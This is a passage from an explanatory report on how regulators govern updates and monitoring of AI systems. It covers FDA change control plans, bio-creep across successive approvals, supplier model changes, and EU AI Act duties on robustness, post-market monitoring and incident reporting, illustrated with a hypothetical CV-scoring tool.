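The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Two changes can be safe separately but not together. For example, a manufacturer might allow its model to be used with a new make of scanner and retrain the model to detect smaller tumours. If the retraining data include few images from the new scanner, the model could get worse on those images while improving on images from the old scanners.

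### Automatic and manual updates

A plan also has to state whether people or software will make each change. In a manual update, a person reviews the retrained model or takes some other step before the device changes. In an automatic update, software makes the change by itself. The FDA uses the term continuous learning only for automatic updates, so a model that engineers retrained and released every week would not count as continuous learning.

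The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates but notes that they add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. A limit on changes to the model's parameters would be easy to enforce, but the forgetting experiments showed that the size of a parameter change is a poor predictor of its effect. It would be better to require each update to pass a fixed test before the software installs it.

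### A change inside a plan and one outside it

One hypothetical example in the guidance is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's.

In the first scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and tests it as planned. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and records the change, but doesn't need a new submission.

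In the second scenario, retraining leaves sensitivity and the false-alarm rate the same, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The requirement is sensible because staff would use an early warning differently from an alarm about a patient who is already unstable. Successful treatment could also make a correct prediction look wrong, as with sepsis alerts.

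A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer carries it out differently. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to determine the correct answers by a different method from the one it promised, so it needs a new submission. Otherwise, a manufacturer could get a poorly performing model to pass by changing the definition of a correct answer.

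### How many devices have a plan

In published counts, most AI devices have no plan, but the share that has one varies. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a count that Patryk Dabek and colleagues published in JAMA Health Forum. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers only 2024, and *April 2026* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for medical software companies, covers a single month.

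| Count | Period | AI devices | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* | 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% |
| Innolitics | April 2026 | 27 | 3 | 11% |

The first two counts are hard to reconcile. If both are right, 28 of the 43 plans date from 2024, leaving 15 for 2023 and 2025 together. The researchers may have selected devices differently or used different definitions of a plan. The April figure is too small to show a trend.

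Of the 28 plans from 2024, 15 were for devices reviewed by the FDA's radiology panel. Fibresolve, which uses a locked model to help diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was updated under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The manufacturer put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

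By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, but few, if any, appear to learn automatically while in use. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for overseeing adaptive medical AI, states that devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, and that even a change within a plan requires controlled validation.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. One likely barrier is that a manufacturer must already know its future changes when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on similar plans in Europe, notes that this is often impossible for innovative devices. A plan that covers only retraining the current model is of little use to a manufacturer that expects to replace the model's whole design next year.

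Users may also fail to notice an update. Among the plans that describe how to notify users, 70% use labelling or instructions and 33% use a notice in the device's interface. A nurse who doesn't know that the software has changed is less likely to connect odd alarms with the update.

### How acceptable updates add up to a bad one

Small losses can add up over a series of device updates, as they can over Cursor's frequent releases. If each update is allowed to lower sensitivity by 0.01, ten updates can lower it by 0.10. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this problem, which it calls bio-creep, a term from drug research. A drug that is slightly worse than an existing one can become the standard for the next drug, which can then be slightly worse again.

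In their framework, an update is acceptable if it isn't much worse on any measure and is better on at least one. If m is the value of a measure, such as sensitivity or specificity, and ε is the loss allowed on it, the rule is

$$m_k(\text{new})\ge m_k(\text{old})-\varepsilon_k\ \text{ for every } k,\qquad m_k(\text{new})>m_k(\text{old})\ \text{ for at least one } k$$

The second condition exists because a manufacturer may profit from a change that doesn't help patients. Feng and colleagues note that companies have used such changes to extend patents, to sell a supposedly improved product, or to make it harder for competitors to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

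But the second condition doesn't prevent bio-creep. If each update raises specificity by 0.001 and lowers sensitivity by 0.01, each update is acceptable compared with the version before it. After ten updates, specificity has risen by 0.01 and sensitivity has fallen by 0.10.

The researchers first consider two simple approval policies, Reset and Baseline. Reset compares each candidate with the version currently in use, which allows the decline just described. Baseline compares each candidate with the version first approved, so the permitted loss stays at 0.01 however many updates there are. But Baseline doesn't protect improvements made since approval.

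Suppose a device has a sensitivity of 0.80 when first approved, and its first update raises this to 0.90. Each later update raises specificity slightly, and the tests have no measurement error.

| A new version must be within 0.01 of | Lowest sensitivity allowed after 11 more updates | After 30 more |
|---|---|---|
| The last version | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| The original | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.79 |
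| Every earlier version | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The FDA guidance calls for testing each new version against both the original and the last version. This limits the total loss relative to the original, but patients could still gradually lose all the improvement made since then. Preventing this would also require comparing each candidate with the best earlier version. A question in the guidance's appendix suggests a similar comparison, since it covers how the manufacturer will compare a new version with "previously validated versions, including the original version".

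The law also limits which version of a device competitors can use as a standard. Most AI devices reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, as 26 of the 27 in Innolitics' April count did. If the earlier device has a plan, the new one must match the version that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. A competitor therefore can't use a version that got worse without FDA review. But if the FDA clears a modified version in a later submission, that version can become the standard, so performance could still decline slowly across submissions unless reviewers check for it.

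### Limiting the total number of mistakes

Real tests also sometimes pass unacceptable updates. Suppose a manufacturer proposes one such update every month for five years, and each has a 5% chance of passing. On average, three of the 60 will pass. Under Reset, each of these becomes the reference for the next comparison, so the losses can exceed the permitted 0.01 per update. Comparing with the original keeps the reference fixed but doesn't reduce the number of unacceptable updates that pass.

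Feng and colleagues therefore designed two policies that limit errors over the whole series of tests, much as a time-uniform bound does for a monitor. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals. BABR limits ratios, including the share of approvals that are bad, so a manufacturer that makes many good updates is allowed a few more mistakes. Both use alpha-investing, in which each test uses up some of the permitted error rate and each successful approval restores some.

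In simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under policies without such limits. BAC and BABR controlled it without greatly reducing the number of beneficial updates approved. This is good evidence that regulators can allow model updates without a steady decline in performance, but the simulations assumed that patients and data sources stayed the same.

Small margins also require a lot of data. Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 4% of patients who have the disease, and are in fact equally good. If the manufacturer runs both on the same patients and accepts a 5% chance of approving a version that is worse by the full margin, an 80% chance of approving the update requires roughly

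$$n\approx 6.2\times\frac{0.04}{\varepsilon^2}$$

patients with the disease.

| Margin ε | Patients with the disease | Possible loss after ten updates, compared with the last version each time | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 620 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

A manufacturer with little data will want a wide margin, but a wider margin lets performance decline more over successive updates if each is compared only with the last version. Michigan Medicine took most of a year to accumulate about 2,500 sepsis cases, so a monthly update with a margin of 0.01 would need data from around ten health systems of that size. A comparison with the original version may need even more patients, because the two models are likely to disagree more often as updates accumulate.

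Labels can also arrive too late for monthly updates. Feng and colleagues cite a blood test for cancer. The study of that test counted a result as correct if a doctor diagnosed cancer within 30 months.

Changes in the patient population also weaken the guarantees. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier method controls errors only if all the data come from the same distribution, and aims to design policies that also work when the distribution shifts. A manufacturer should run the original model on current patients instead of relying on its old test score. If a hospital starts to treat sicker patients, a new version may score lower than the original once did, even if it is the better model.

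### What the FDA has asked about monitoring

A plan governs changes that the manufacturer makes, but a locked model can also get worse as its surroundings change. The FDA requested public comment on this problem in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025). It notes that manufacturers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in a changing environment.

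The FDA's 15 questions cover most of the monitoring loop, including which metrics manufacturers and hospitals use, where the data come from, what triggers a closer look and how people respond when performance declines. The FDA was particularly interested in methods already in large-scale clinical use. The request sets no requirements, and its questions about basic definitions suggest that the FDA had not settled on a standard method.

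According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in a device's performance because such a decline isn't a reportable event. For example, if an AI tool's sensitivity in detecting tumours on scans falls from 90% to 85%, each additional missed tumour looks like one of the misses doctors already expect.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the FDA is asking before it has much experience. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions in the paper, on subjects from risk assessment to AI agents. The FDA states on its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy.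 The FDA invited comments until 19 October 2026.

According to the law firm Covington (2026), the paper rates risk by how far the software directs its user or acts on its own, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that summarises a patient's history for a doctor would generally rate as lower risk than software that adjusts an insulin dose. The FDA (2026) suggests matching the amount of monitoring to the risk.

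Applied Clinical Trials (2026) lists three of the monitoring methods under discussion. Repeating a benchmark can show that the model has changed, monitoring for drift can show that the patients or their requests have changed, and clinicians' reviews of a sample of outputs supply ground-truth labels. As in Cao's design, the first two methods, which are cheaper, could determine when to ask clinicians for more reviews.

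### When a supplier changes the model

A device manufacturer may build its product on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many products can use. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the supplier may control which requests the model refuses, how it formats its output, and which versions are available. A change to any of these can affect the device even if the manufacturer changes nothing.

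A small change in the format of a model's output could be dangerous. For example, a device might sort patients' messages by looking for the words "urgency: high" in a model's output. If the model writes "high urgency" instead after an update, the device will no longer recognise any message as urgent, even though the model's medical judgement is as good as before. A regression test of the whole device would catch this fault, which a benchmark of the model's medical knowledge would miss.

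A predetermined plan is a poor fit for a supplier's model updates, because the manufacturer can't describe in detail a change that another company hasn't yet designed. The manufacturer could still specify the tests that any new supplier version must pass. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options for handling changes, from internal documentation to prior FDA authorisation. Requiring authorisation for every supplier update would be safest only if the old version stayed available during the review. If the supplier retires the old version, the manufacturer has to either use an unreviewed model or take the device out of use.

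According to Katten (2026), monitoring may have to cover the foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own software. Manufacturers could detect small changes in language-model services with tests that cost little to run every hour. Because detecting a change doesn't reverse it, they would still need a contract that guarantees notice of updates and continued access to old versions.

The discussion paper also raises the idea of a voluntary master file. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* explains that a model supplier could confidentially give the FDA details of the model's design, the origin of its training data and the supplier's commitments on updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device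 was safe and effective. The commitments on updates would probably be the most useful part, but a supplier with many other customers may have little reason to make them for a few device manufacturers.

### Less evidence before sale in return for more afterwards

In its proposal with the widest consequences, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale if it can rely more on monitoring afterwards. Covington interprets this as a possible shift of some assurance to after sale. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit from faster authorisation, had asked an FDA advisory committee for such a trade-off and considers it the most important idea in the paper.

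The argument in favour is that testing before sale can't cover everything people will ask a generative device, or show how they will act on its answers. Large trials also delay devices that could help patients. To show with 95% confidence that a device makes a harmful error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, a manufacturer needs 30,000 uses without such an error. A widely sold device might reach 30,000 uses in a month.

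But a use of the device counts as evidence only if someone checks the result. Suppose a device handles 1,000 cases a day and clinicians review 1% of them. Reviewing 30,000 cases would then take more than eight years. If the true rate of harmful errors were 1 in 1,000, the device would make about one a day, and the reviewers would see one roughly every 100 days. More monitoring after sale can replace evidence from before sale only if it includes far more checking than this, or if errors are obvious to users, who then report them.

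The trade therefore makes most sense for devices whose errors do little harm and are noticed quickly, such as one that drafts a letter for a doctor to read, and least sense where errors are serious and hard to notice, such as a missed early cancer. Patients would also bear the risk while the evidence accumulated, so they should at least know that the device has less evidence behind it.

If monitoring shows poor results, someone must also be able to restrict or withdraw the device, even if hospitals have come to depend on it. A manufacturer that has already sold its device has less reason to look for problems than one still waiting for authorisation, so the FDA would need the power to demand the data and act on them. The discussion paper does not address whether the FDA's existing legal authority is enough for the approaches it describes.

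## European Union law on monitoring high-risk AI systems

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers many kinds of high-risk AI system besides medical devices. It requires the companies that sell these systems to monitor their performance after sale and to reassess them after major changes. The systems must also tolerate faults. Most of these requirements do not apply yet.

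An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, or if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Those uses include hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Cars and aircraft stay mostly under their own industries' rules, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk, so these duties would not have covered the faults in Claude or GPT-4o's flattery.

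Suppose a small company sells software that scores job applications, and 40 employers use the scores to decide whom to interview. The company retrains the model every quarter on recruiters' recent decisions. Under the Act, the company is the provider and each employer is a deployer.

### Faults and feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment. A provider may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't make a fallback compulsory. The CV tool still needs one. If it can't extract the text from a file, it should pass the application to a recruiter without a score, because otherwise the applicant will seem to have no qualifications.

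Applicants can also try to manipulate the tool, for example by hiding flattering text in white letters on a white page. Article 15 requires measures against such inputs where appropriate.

Developers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. The CV tool has this problem because recruiters mostly interview the people it scores highly, so retraining on their decisions reinforces its earlier scoring patterns. The provider could counter this by having recruiters judge a random sample of applications without seeing the scores. That sample would also show whether the tool was rejecting good applicants.

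It is less clear that the rule applies to the CV tool, which engineers retrain by hand. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes systems that keep learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The feedback loop is equally strong whether retraining is manual or automatic.

### What the provider can see

Article 72 requires the provider to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check that the system still complies with the Act. The provider must describe its methods in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. For the CV tool, it would make sense to log each score, the model version that produced it, any failure to read the file, and the recruiter's decision.

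When a recruiter uses a high-risk AI tool, the recruiter's decision is in the employer's records. Article 72 of the EU AI Act states only that relevant data "may be provided by deployers", which here means employers. Article 26 requires employers to monitor the tool according to its instructions and inform the provider "where relevant". They must report a risk or a serious incident, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige them to send routine figures.

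This gap could hide serious discrimination. Suppose each employer receives applications from 100 men and 100 women each quarter, and the two groups are equally qualified on average. The tool used to recommend 20% of each group, but after an update it recommends only 12% of the women. Using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, one employer would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the difference, while five employers who pooled their figures would have a chance of more than 95%. The provider therefore doesn't need data from all 40, but if it gets none, the discrimination could easily continue unnoticed.

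The Act partly addresses this difficulty, which also came up in NIST's workshops. Employers have to follow the instructions for use, so the provider can use the instructions to specify which figures to send and how often. The provider still can't inspect an employer that ignores them. The provider will learn least about police systems, since neither article covers the sensitive operational data of law-enforcement authorities.

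Checking for ethnic discrimination is harder because EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets both providers and deployers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, if not before, so the provider can't keep the same records indefinitely as a baseline for later versions.

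Employers must also keep the tool's automatic logs, as far as they control them, for at least six months. That may be too short if an employer judges new staff after a year, because the logs could be gone before anyone knows whether the scores were right.

Article 26 also requires employers to tell job applicants that they are using an AI hiring tool. Applicants who know this can question a rejection, which gives the authorities a source of evidence independent of both the employer and the tool's provider.

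### Which retraining needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Among Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, so the CV tool's provider assesses its own product. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA reviews a manufacturer's change plan before the manufacturer can rely on it.

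Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and documented.

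Suppose the original documentation for the CV tool provides for retraining the tool every quarter on new applications from existing customers, and sets minimum results for accuracy and for equal treatment of men and women.

| Change | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining, all minimum results met | No | The provider planned and assessed it |
| Quarterly retraining, but recommendations for women fall below the minimum | Yes, if the provider releases it | The result is outside the plan and may affect compliance |
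| Replacement of the model with a language model from another company | Probably | Recital 128 gives a change of software architecture as an example |
| Sale of the same tool for deciding whom to dismiss | Yes | The intended purpose has changed |

In the second case, the provider should keep the old version in service and repair the new one. The first case doesn't depend on whether quarterly retraining counts as continuing to learn, because the general definition already excludes planned changes. The Commission was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to a list on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments exchange information.

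As with medical devices, small permitted losses in performance could add up over many updates, and the Act doesn't specify which earlier version each update should be compared with. However, Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, so a sensible plan would rule out any version less accurate than declared.

### After a serious incident

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by the CV tool could qualify even if nobody is physically hurt.

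*Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and sets these limits:

| Incident | Latest report after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

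Suppose an employer discovers on 1 March that the latest version of its AI tool is rejecting women who have taken parental leave. The employer must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. It must also suspend use if using the tool as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act covers. The provider must report by 16 March at the latest. If the tool has discriminated in several countries, the authorities might treat this as a widespread infringement, and the deadline would be 3 March.

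The time limit may start when the employer becomes aware of the incident, so an employer that waits ten days to tell the provider could leave the provider only five days to report. If the employer can't reach the provider, the employer has to take over the provider's reporting duties. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Commission's draft guidance counts a provider as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. A small provider that nobody can contact at weekends could easily miss the 24-hour limit.

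The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. This rule would have been useful in the Medicare case, in which OpenAI attributed a 29-day gap largely to checking the facts. Besides setting a reporting deadline, the Act requires providers to monitor their systems, so they can't lawfully avoid reports by not looking for incidents. These rules probably would not have covered OpenAI's experimental agent, though, because it was not a high-risk product on the European market.

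After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During its investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A hasty rollback could destroy evidence, for example by overwriting the faulty version. The provider should save a complete copy of that version with its logs, inform the authorities and then restore the earlier version. Meanwhile, the employers can stop using the tool. The authority has seven days from the provider's report to take appropriate measures.

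For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. If a sepsis alarm in a European hospital harmed a patient's health, the article would therefore not require a report.

### What applies now

The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 15, Article 26 and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. They will apply to Annex III uses, such as the CV tool, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

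The European Union did not postpone Article 72 or Article 73 in the same way. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial tracker, therefore lists both as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in products such as medical devices. This reading follows the dates in the Act, but the duties probably have little effect so far, because the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply yet, and neither do the requirements against which a provider would measure compliance.

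Article 111(2) strengthens that doubt. Under it, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply only if their design changes significantly after that date. If the CV company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The Act doesn't make clear whether quarterly retraining counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, the provider of an old tool could avoid the monitoring duties for years while a new competitor had to meet them. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

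### The template, the guidance and the standards

Providers still lack much of the practical help that the Act promised. The Commission was originally supposed to adopt a harmonised template for monitoring plans through a binding legal act. The Omnibus removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the CV tool's provider has to comply. The European Union made this change so that providers could fit monitoring to their own organisation. That is reasonable for a law that covers both hiring software and medical devices, but different measures and formats will make it harder for authorities to compare similar products.

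The guidance on serious incidents was due on 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template nearly eight weeks late and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). It does not appear to have adopted a final version. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early-warning system that should let authorities identify harmful patterns. For that to work, providers need to agree on what to report.

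The harmonised standards matter most for testing, because Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. It calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulties of applying such terms to machine learning and aims to help connect legal language with technical research.

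The argument for leaving numerical thresholds out of the Act is that no single figure could suit both a CV tool and a tumour detector. Standards can set methods for each kind of system, and a provider that follows the relevant standard is presumed to comply. But the standards are late, which the European Union gave as one of its reasons for the Omnibus. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, according to a document from the Council of the European Union. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are delayed again. In that case, each provider will have to choose its own thresholds and defend them to the authorities.

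### The cost for small firms

The European Union acknowledges in the Omnibus that complying with the Act has been a heavier burden than it expected. It has extended simplified quality management, previously available only to the smallest firms, to all small and medium-sized firms. Article 72 also requires only monitoring that is proportionate to the technology and the risk.

These concessions reduce paperwork more than they reduce testing. Suppose the CV tool normally agrees with recruiters who haven't seen its scores on 85% of applications, and the provider wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop in agreement to 80%. It needs these recruiters to judge about 710 applications from before an update and 710 from after it. At five minutes each, every new version requires about 60 hours of review, regardless of the company's size. The provider could divide the work among its 40 customers by asking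 each to review 18 applications a quarter, which would take each customer an hour and a half.
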